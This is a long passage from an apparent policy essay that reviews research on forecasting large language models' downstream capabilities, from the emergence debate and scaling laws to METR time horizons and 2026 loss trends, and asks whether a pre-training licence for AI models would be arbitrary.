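Researchers have tried several ways to forecast how well a larger model will do on a particular task, called its downstream performance. They usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. Some forecasts are quite good, but mostly for skills that smaller models already show to some degree, while a regulator would most want a warning about skills that no model has yet.

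### The dispute over emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples of abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had, which they called emergent. As training compute increases, scores on tasks that test these abilities stay at the level of guessing and then rise sharply, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models.

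Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, models trained with 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

Experts also misjudged what more compute would do. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's basic design was the problem and suggested trying another. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times the compute, and it scored better than guessing.

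The abilities that Wei and colleagues listed appeared at between 9 × 10^19 and 2.5 × 10^24 training operations, an almost 30,000-fold range. The threshold for a given ability could also change. One team found that training models to follow instructions helped only at around 10^23 operations, but another soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design. Current models do all these tasks easily, but researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

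Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), of Stanford University, replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets credit only if it gets all of them right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability p^20.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
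|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

A developer who tested models at 0.80 and 0.85 would see almost no success, although the models were improving steadily. Two more improvements of the same size, to 0.95, would raise the success rate to 36 percent.

The Stanford team tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they used many more test problems, they found that even the smallest models got some sums completely right. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities Wei had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of scoring. Finally, they created a jump on purpose by giving an image-recognition model credit only if it classified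 several images correctly in a row.

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the models' loss on the right answer improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while their scores stayed flat, but this did not let them predict when the scores would rise.

The reply says only that some of the claimed jumps are mirages, and leaves open whether others are real. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, went further and presented it as a reason to stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

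Later experiments supported that caution. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used a graded score, the probability that models gave to the right answer, and still found jumps on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on certain tasks models did no better than random guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a particular value, whether the scores were graded or all-or-nothing.

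### Why a regulator can't use a gentler score

Even where the Stanford explanation is right, it gives a regulator little reassurance. Snell and colleagues pointed out that the measure policymakers care about most may be all-or-nothing by nature. An intruder who gets 19 of 20 steps right, for example, may still fail to get into the network.

Forecasting the individual steps and multiplying them together greatly enlarges any error. For a task of n steps,

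P = p^n = e^(−nℓ)

where P is the chance of completing the task and ℓ = −ln p is the model's loss on one step. An error in ℓ is therefore multiplied by n. Suppose a developer forecasts that a model will get each of 20 steps right with probability 0.90, give or take 0.03. This would be a good forecast, but the chance of completing the task could be anywhere from 6 to 23 percent. Longer tasks are less forgiving. With 100 steps and a forecast of 0.99 give or take 0.005, the range is 22 to 61 percent.

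Real tasks also don't fit the formula exactly. A model may notice a mistake and correct it, which makes success more likely than the formula predicts. Or one step may be much harder than the rest. If a model gets 19 steps right with probability 0.99 and the last with probability 0.05, its average is 0.94. Twenty steps at that average would give a 31 percent chance of success, but the real chance is 4 percent. A later model that learned only the hard step would succeed about 80 percent of the time, a jump that would be hard to predict from the earlier model's average accuracy.

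Low success rates matter too, because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A model with that success rate also has a 37 percent chance of failing every problem on a 100-problem benchmark, so its developer could report a score of zero for a skill that an attacker could already use by trying repeatedly.

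### How scoring loosens the link to loss

Most benchmarks in these experiments are multiple-choice, which also makes capabilities harder to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem using twelve benchmarks and five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers calculated how closely the models' results tracked their training compute.

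The researchers first measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer out of everything it might have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this probability correlated closely with compute (above 0.75) for about 90 percent of the questions. When they instead calculated the probability of the right answer relative to the other answer choices, the share of questions with such a close correlation fell to 40 percent. It fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

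Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, since each wrong option gets 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option. A forecaster therefore has to predict how much probability a larger model will give each wrong option, and for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Errors in these predictions don't cancel out over many questions.

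The team also tried the Brier score, a graded measure that the 2023 paper had used to make jumps disappear, but it did not restore the lost correlation with compute. A graded score can make a curve look smoother without making it much easier to predict.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks of an earlier study to see how often models' scores followed a simple curve as their loss fell. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

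The trends also depended on apparently minor choices, such as the text used to measure loss. The earlier study had trained models on different collections of web text, and researchers can compare such models only by measuring their loss on a common sample. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, models trained on two of the collections followed the same curve when the sample was web text, but one collection looked much better when the sample was computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a text, changing the sample reversed the collections' order.

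Lourie, Hu and Cho then compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's, where the questions had more answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar. Some of the irregular tasks might therefore look more orderly with a wider range of models. The 39 percent figure covers one set of tasks and, as Lourie and colleagues acknowledge, current practice, which better methods could improve.

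### Forecasting scores directly from compute

The most encouraging results come from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and forecast benchmark scores from compute alone. Their formula is

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of problems that the model gets right, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, and C is the training compute. They fit A and α separately for each benchmark.

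With an invented value of 0.3 for α, ten times the compute halves −ln Q. A score of 1 percent then rises to 10 percent, and three further tenfold increases raise it to 32, 56 and 75 percent. The score follows a simple rule throughout, though someone who had tested only the smallest models might call the ability emergent. The 20-step example would give a formula of the same form if the loss on each step fell as a power of compute. In that sense the Apple results support the Stanford argument, since a forecaster who knows the curve can predict the rise.

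The Apple team based this on 130 training runs, the largest with 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. They used twelve benchmarks covering science, common sense, general knowledge, school mathematics and programming. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, but 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematics word problems. On LBPP, a hard programming test, the error was 1.5 points, or 13 percent of the score, because the score was low.

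Earlier researchers had usually forecast a loss first and then converted it into a score. When the Apple team tried this two-step method on their own models, the average error was 4.4 to 4.7 points, against 1.5 for their formula in the same comparison. The two-step method often fitted the smaller runs better but predicted the larger ones worse, because errors in the first step carried over into the second. The team also fitted a formula for how success on programming problems rises with repeated attempts, and its predictions were off by an average of 2.8 points. A regulator could use a similar formula to estimate what an attacker would achieve by trying repeatedly.

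The team left out scores less than 5 points above guessing because these were too erratic to fit. Their main training mix was 75 percent web text, 15 percent code and 10 percent mathematics. When they used only web text, the formula still worked for general knowledge and reasoning, but the models did no better than chance on mathematics and programming. They tested only one training recipe and did not test post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can substantially change a model's scores without any more pretraining compute.

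The largest run in the Apple experiments used about 4 × 10^22 operations, 1/2,500 of the 10^26 in the American bills. To forecast a run of 10^26 operations from 6.7 times less compute, a developer would need a trial run of about 1.5 × 10^25. The trial would cost very roughly 15 percent as much as the main run and would exceed the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. If licensing used that threshold, a regulator who asked for such a forecast would first have to decide whether to permit the trial. Developers may be able to forecast from much smaller runs, as OpenAI reported doing for GPT-4 on a programming test, but the Apple experiments did not test such a long extrapolation.

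### When equal loss means equal ability

Loss is a better guide to ability when the training data stay the same. Du and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining loss performed equally well on various tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training text. All the models used the same data source, architecture and method of splitting text into tokens.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these conditions matter by comparing more than 6,000 checkpoints, saved copies of models at different points in training, and changing one factor at a time. Model size, optimiser settings and the length of text a model reads at once had little or no effect on the relation between general loss and loss on test questions. Replacing the transformer, the standard architecture, with a very different one called Mamba also made little difference.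 Changing the pretraining data shifted the relation substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from one dataset shifted it slightly.

*Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues' 2026 study of hyperparameter tuning, calls this the "perplexity-capability correspondence". Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports the same pattern for models trained with various methods of stretching a limited supply of text. Their average scores all fell on one curve when plotted against loss.

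The correspondence between loss and abilities could help a regulator when a developer changes a model's architecture but keeps the data, because tests of one model give a reasonable idea of what another with the same loss can do. But no one can use it to predict which abilities will appear at a loss that no model has reached, and it does not hold for a new generation trained on different data.

This result is also weaker than it sounds, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues mostly measured the loss on the right answer to each test question, not whether the model chose that answer. A Mamba model's loss on ARC Challenge followed the expected curve closely even though the model never did better than guessing. The final score also depends on how likely the model thinks the wrong options are, so a forecast of the score can still be wrong when the loss is predictable.

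A regulator who ranks models by pretraining loss can also misjudge which will be more capable after post-training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared versions of a one-billion-parameter model that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. The version with the usual setting had a pretraining loss of 2.609. A version with ten times as much weight decay had a worse loss, 2.706, but did noticeably better on reasoning problems after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular kind of task.

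*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found that open models with the same average loss could differ considerably in their performance on individual tasks, and proposed giving more weight to the tokens that matter for each skill. In related work, Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks from a model's probabilities on individual tokens and its scores so far. After seeing the first 20 percent of a training run, the network predicted later scores to within 2.0 percentage points on average. The usual formula based on average loss was off by 3.6 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. On unfamiliar model families, the formula's error was about four times as large as on familiar ones.

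The network also gave ranges for its predictions, which most other methods don't. The ranges were meant to contain 80 percent of the results and contained 77.6 percent. But Hu and colleagues' method can only forecast a run that is already under way, so it would suit a review during training better than a decision beforehand.

### Looking for a skill before it appears

If every existing model scores no better than chance, there is no curve to extend. Snell and colleagues found a partial way round this. They fine-tuned small models on examples of the task, and these models began to beat guessing at a higher loss, and therefore with less pretraining, than models that had only seen a few examples in the prompt. The more examples they used for fine-tuning, the earlier this happened. They fitted the relation with

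E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C

where D is the number of examples, E is the pretraining loss at which the skill appears, and k, α and C are fitted constants. By reducing D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, they could estimate when an ordinary model would acquire the skill.

The team made their forecasts from partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They identified the right loss to within 0.1 on four benchmarks. For MMLU and GSM8K, they could do this using models trained with a quarter of the necessary compute, but for CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammar, they needed models trained with about half.

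A margin of 0.1 is generous, because a developer at this scale needs very roughly five times the compute to lower the loss by that much, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula. A forecast could therefore count as successful even if its error, measured in compute, was larger than the fourfold lead it provided. Many of the actual errors were much smaller.

Snell's team also tried a harder task, the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. None of Meta's Llama 2 models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, could solve more than 0.2 percent of them. The team predicted that the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but could not check this because no such model existed. Later models program very well, but they can't be used to test the prediction because they were trained on different data.

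In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) looked for warning signs inside the model. The experiment used 30 small language models with identical settings but different random starting points, and tracked when each learned induction, which means continuing a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Before a model can do this, it develops a simpler component that looks back at the previous token. The time at which this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned induction, and typically gave a warning of about 15 percent of the training run. A rule based on training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only a fifteenth to a twentieth as much warning.

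Howe then designed an artificial language in which the component was useful for other reasons. The simple rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the model could not learn induction, but a rule that also checked other parts of the mechanism gave none. This works because researchers already know how small models carry out induction. Nobody has a comparable account of how a frontier model breaks into a computer network. Howe limits the claim to small models and skills with known precursors.

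### Reconciling the results

The studies appear to contradict one another partly because they set themselves different problems.

| Study | Basis for the forecast | What it tried to predict | Was the skill already visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Smaller runs with the same data and recipe | Scores on 12 benchmarks | Yes |
| Lourie, Hu and Cho | Loss on a common sample of text | Scores on 46 tasks | On some tasks |
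| Hu and colleagues | The first 20 percent of the same run | Later scores on 66 tasks | On some tasks |
| Snell and colleagues | Smaller models after fine-tuning | The loss at which scores leave chance level | No |
| Howe | A component forming in the same run | When one known skill appears | No |

The 39 percent figure and Apple's 2-point error are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data and recipe constant, chose well-known benchmarks and discarded scores close to chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho included many more tasks, including some on which the models showed little or no progress. A developer can probably achieve roughly Apple's accuracy for a familiar skill if its small and large models share the same data and recipe. It should expect much lower accuracy for a skill chosen because it is dangerous rather than because it is easy to measure.

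Performance on GSM8K depends heavily on the training data. Snell's models with 7 and 13 billion parameters only began to beat guessing on these problems during training. Apple's largest models used a broadly similar amount of compute, between 10^22 and 10^23 operations, but a tenth of their data came from a collection of worked mathematics, and they solved roughly half the problems.

None of these experiments tried to forecast a dangerous capability. Snell and colleagues mention deception, biological risk and malicious software as reasons for their work, but they tested models on exam questions, mathematics, grammar and programming. Forecasting dangerous capabilities is probably harder because small models are too weak to show much dangerous skill, and because a developer using the fine-tuning method would have to collect examples of the dangerous task and deliberately train models to do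 it. Snell's team also warned that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents, which have to combine many skills. A model that hacks into networks is an agent of this kind.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tested whether models would give instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. It used the most worrying responses from a limited evaluation to forecast whether misuse would succeed after release, when a model receives far more requests. This method applies directly to the problem of repeated attempts, but it only works on a model that already exists.

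Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, came closer to forecasting a dangerous skill in future models. One of their three benchmarks was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. They estimated a future model's general rating from its release date, and its benchmark score from that rating. A regulator could use such a forecast to judge what the industry's models will be able to do by a certain date. Because the forecast depends only on release date, it would not help the regulator decide between two companies planning to release models on the same day, even if one had trained its model heavily on hacking.

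## Forecasts checked against frontier models as built

Most published experiments used models far smaller than those a licence would cover, but OpenAI and Meta have also forecast results for their largest models and compared the forecasts with the actual results. Their forecasts for GPT-4 in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024 were good. Since then, developers have found new ways to make models more capable, and progress has been faster than several trends that people had been extrapolating.

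### GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without using any results from the run itself. According to its technical report on the model, it measured loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data, and fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models that it had trained in the same way. C is training compute and c is the loss floor. The exponent b is negative, so the loss approaches the floor as compute grows. None of the smaller models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10^21 operations if GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25. GPT-4's loss landed almost exactly on the curve. OpenAI published the chart without the constants, so outsiders can't calculate the error precisely.

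OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that produce a working program. OpenAI fitted

−(average of ln pass rate) = α / C^k

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. This is nearly the formula that Apple's researchers later used for whole benchmarks. It needs problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published a chart for one group of 23 problems, on which the forecast was very accurate, and reported that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

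The 15 problems that OpenAI left out come closest in this test to measuring a skill that small models lack. OpenAI also reported a result it could not have extrapolated. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Performance had been falling as models got larger, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register forecasts of capabilities before training future large models, and hoped other developers would do the same. It does not appear to have published any such forecasts for its later flagship models.

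Meta used scaling laws to choose the size of Llama 3 as well as to forecast its performance. It trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using at most 10^22 operations each, and calculated that the best model for a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations would have 402 billion parameters. The model it built had 405 billion. Meta forecast the ARC Challenge score with the two-step method of forecasting a loss and converting it into a score, and the result was slightly too low. The loss forecast covered a 3,800-fold increase in compute. The conversion was a much shorter extrapolation because Meta also used its older Llama 2 models for that step, the largest of which had taken about 8 × 10^23 operations to train.

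### Why compute says less about ability than it did

Pretraining took most of the compute for these models, so training compute was a fair measure of the effort that went into them. Much of the improvement since 2024 has come from sources other than pretraining.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks, a computer marks the results, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. A regulator could not have predicted the difference from even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss.

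A finished model can also do better if it spends more computation on each question. In 2024 OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, solved 74 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition with one attempt at each. When OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, the figure rose to 83 percent with no further training. The extra computation costs money, and Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required costlier models. A determined attacker may be willing to pay more per task than the developer did in its tests.

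Developers and users also keep improving a finished model's performance by giving it a web browser or a place to run code, writing software that lets it work in many steps, or fine-tuning it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed such methods in 2023 and found that most raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

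These causes are hard to separate because they appeared together. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared, when developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. If so, the speed-up depended partly on what developers chose to train for.

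Pretraining compute is also a changing measure, because the same amount produces a better model each year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, and better recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model and fairly easy tests, so the figures may not hold for frontier models.

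### Which limits held

Compute may still limit what post-training can achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, published in February 2026, tested this with about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones, mostly from models with public weights. For each benchmark, it estimated the score that 98 percent of post-trained models with a given amount of pretraining compute would fall below, and treated that score as the attainable limit. It then fitted the limit to models from one period and checked it on models from the next.

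| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 operations | Did the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 56% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |
| BBH | A mixture of hard reasoning tasks | 70% | Yes |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | It moved somewhat |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition mathematics | 54% | No, it kept rising |

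On the four benchmarks where the limit stayed stable, the share of new models below it was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. The two limits that moved were for skills that post-training improves most. Pretrained models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, but well below it in mathematics and instruction-following.

This was an easy test, because the three later periods lasted only three months each and ended in March 2025, and the researchers checked the limits only within the range of compute they had already seen. Their formula was off by 2.2 percentage points on average, against 3.6 for a method that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped only modestly. The limit also excludes, by design, the top 2 percent of models, which a safety regulator would care about most. Hacking is probably more like mathematics than exam knowledge, because a computer can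 often check whether an attack worked, which lets developers train for it.

### Loss itself sped up in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the loss of the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed loss as a measure that developers could share. The loss fell from about 0.99 to under 0.8 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). This means the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37 percent to more than 45 percent.

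Most of the fall in loss was recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra and Denain (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Extending the old line from February to November would have predicted a fall of about 0.017. The fall on the new line was about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

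A scaling law would normally lead us to expect the opposite, because if compute grows by a constant percentage each year, the loss approaches its floor in smaller and smaller steps. So either OpenAI increased its compute unusually quickly or its methods and data improved. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same scores plotted against training compute, which would help separate these explanations.

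A fairly ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed this and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits the long flat stretch in the data, where GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 despite coming almost three years later (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

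Part of the change in slope may also be an artefact. OpenAI began using a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the scores may not correct for this. If the new tokens held 10 percent more text on average, a model that predicted text equally well would have about 10 percent higher loss per token. That would have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and made the later acceleration look sharper. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

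The break in the trend does not show that scaling laws failed, because OpenAI's forecasts for each run may have been accurate. It published the measured losses but not those forecasts. The forecast by date did fail, and a regulator who relied on the industry's past pace would have been badly wrong about 2026. With the developer's own small-scale results, the regulator might have had a good estimate of the loss.

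Even that estimate would have left out what reinforcement learning adds. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, acknowledges this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Larsen, Lifland and Westover think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

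The lower losses came with new skills, including expert-level cybersecurity and results on open mathematical problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, replied to Pachocki's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The published experiments do not contradict this sweeping claim. According to Larsen and his co-authors, Pachocki lists the gap between loss and practical evaluations as one weakness of his proposal.

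### A trend forecast after twenty months

METR also produced the best-known forecast of general ability. It times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to their chance of success. The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If s were 1, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

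In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. As Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) recount, METR predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. The trend is simple to extend:

h = 1 hour × 2^(m/7)

where m is the number of months since March 2025. By November 2026, 20 months later, the best horizon should have been 2^(20/7), or about 7.2 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

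| Date | Horizon implied by the seven-month trend | Horizon METR reported | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1 hour | About 1 hour | |
| November 2025 | 2.2 hours | 4.8 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | 8 months |
| November 2026 | 7.2 hours | Up to 27 hours, on newer tasks | 13 months |

The figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 comes from episode *47* of the podcast AXRP (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. It was very uncertain, with METR's range running from under 2 hours to over 20. Other 2025 models stayed closer to the trend. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that four of them, including o3 and GPT-5, reached the predicted task lengths one to three months early.

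The forecast was right about the direction and roughly right for the first few months, but after 20 months it was too low by a factor of 3.7. However, METR changed its tasks in between. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the 27 hours and the original one hour don't come from quite the same test. The reported growth rates also don't fit a single curve. Doubling every 3.6 months from one hour in March 2025 would have given 47 hours by November 2026, but growing from 1 to 27 hours in that time takes a doubling every 4.2 months. Growth may have sped up during the period, or the new tasks may give shorter horizons.

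Uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks probably does not explain the miss. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in those times. A systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Dividing the 27 hours by 2.3 and leaving the starting point unchanged still gives nearly 12 hours, well above the forecast. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used stronger people for harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time.

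Increasing the time horizon by the same factor also need not mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a reason to be wary of fitting a straight line through all the data. The easy stretch does not explain the speed-up, because the best models had already passed it by March 2025.

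The forecast depended heavily on which past data the forecaster chose. Growth had been faster since 2024, and Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. That rate implies 32 hours by November 2026, close to the reported 27, but in March 2025 nobody could be sure the faster growth would last. The choice of rate also greatly affects planning. At seven months per doubling from one hour, models would reach a month of work, about 167 hours, in mid-2029. At 3.6 months per doubling from 27 hours, they would reach it around September 2027.

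### The general level and a named hazard

Specialists still disagree about why progress has sped up, which makes models' general ability hard to forecast even a year or two ahead. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called this degree of AI-driven acceleration "very unexpected" and shortened their forecasts (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

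nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers another reading. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The second change may just be the same gain from reinforcement learning arriving later at another company. In that case the speed-up need not repeat itself, whereas if AI is speeding up AI research, progress may accelerate further.

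Forecasts of general ability can still be useful. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used their date-based method to predict that the best AI agents would solve 87 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, by the start of 2026. The leading score by then was about 81 percent. Governments can use such forecasts to decide how soon they need better cyber defences or more inspectors.

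A good forecast for one kind of task can mislead about another. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, even though horizons on tasks with checkable answers were growing quickly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from general capability scores were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's data on its own research work. Real research is messier than benchmark tasks, so the comparison does not show that METR measured its tasks wrongly. But a regulator could not infer a model's usefulness for a particular kind of work, or a particular crime, directly from the general trend.

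Anthropic's Mythos models show how large the gap can be for a dangerous skill. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. When the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, its security researchers described a test using flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned these flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

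Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to do this, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic knew it was building a stronger model, so its staff may well have expected better hacking. It also charged about five times as much for the model as for Opus 4.6, which suggests that the model was much larger. But the company does not appear to have published a forecast made before training, so outsiders can't tell whether it expected an increase anywhere near this large.

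The earlier results would have been little help in making a forecast, because two successes in several hundred attempts are too few to fit a reliable curve and do not show whether a single hard step was holding the model back. Anthropic learned how well Mythos Preview could attack software by testing it after training. At first, it gave access only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

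## Is a licence granted before training bound to be arbitrary?

A regulator asked to approve Mythos Preview before training would not have had the evidence that Anthropic later got by testing it. Opponents of licensing can build a general argument on cases like this:

1. A licence needs a standard that applicants can meet or fail.
2. For a safety licence, the standard must concern risk.
3. A model's risk depends on its capabilities.
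4. Nobody can know those capabilities before training.
5. Officials would therefore have to rely on a proxy for risk, such as compute, or on their own discretion, and either would be arbitrary.

A licence could be arbitrary in three ways. Officials might have no reasons that a court would accept. They might have such reasons for a rule that covers the wrong models. Or they might be free to favour some companies over others. A licence could avoid one of these faults and still have another.

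### What a regulator can judge before training

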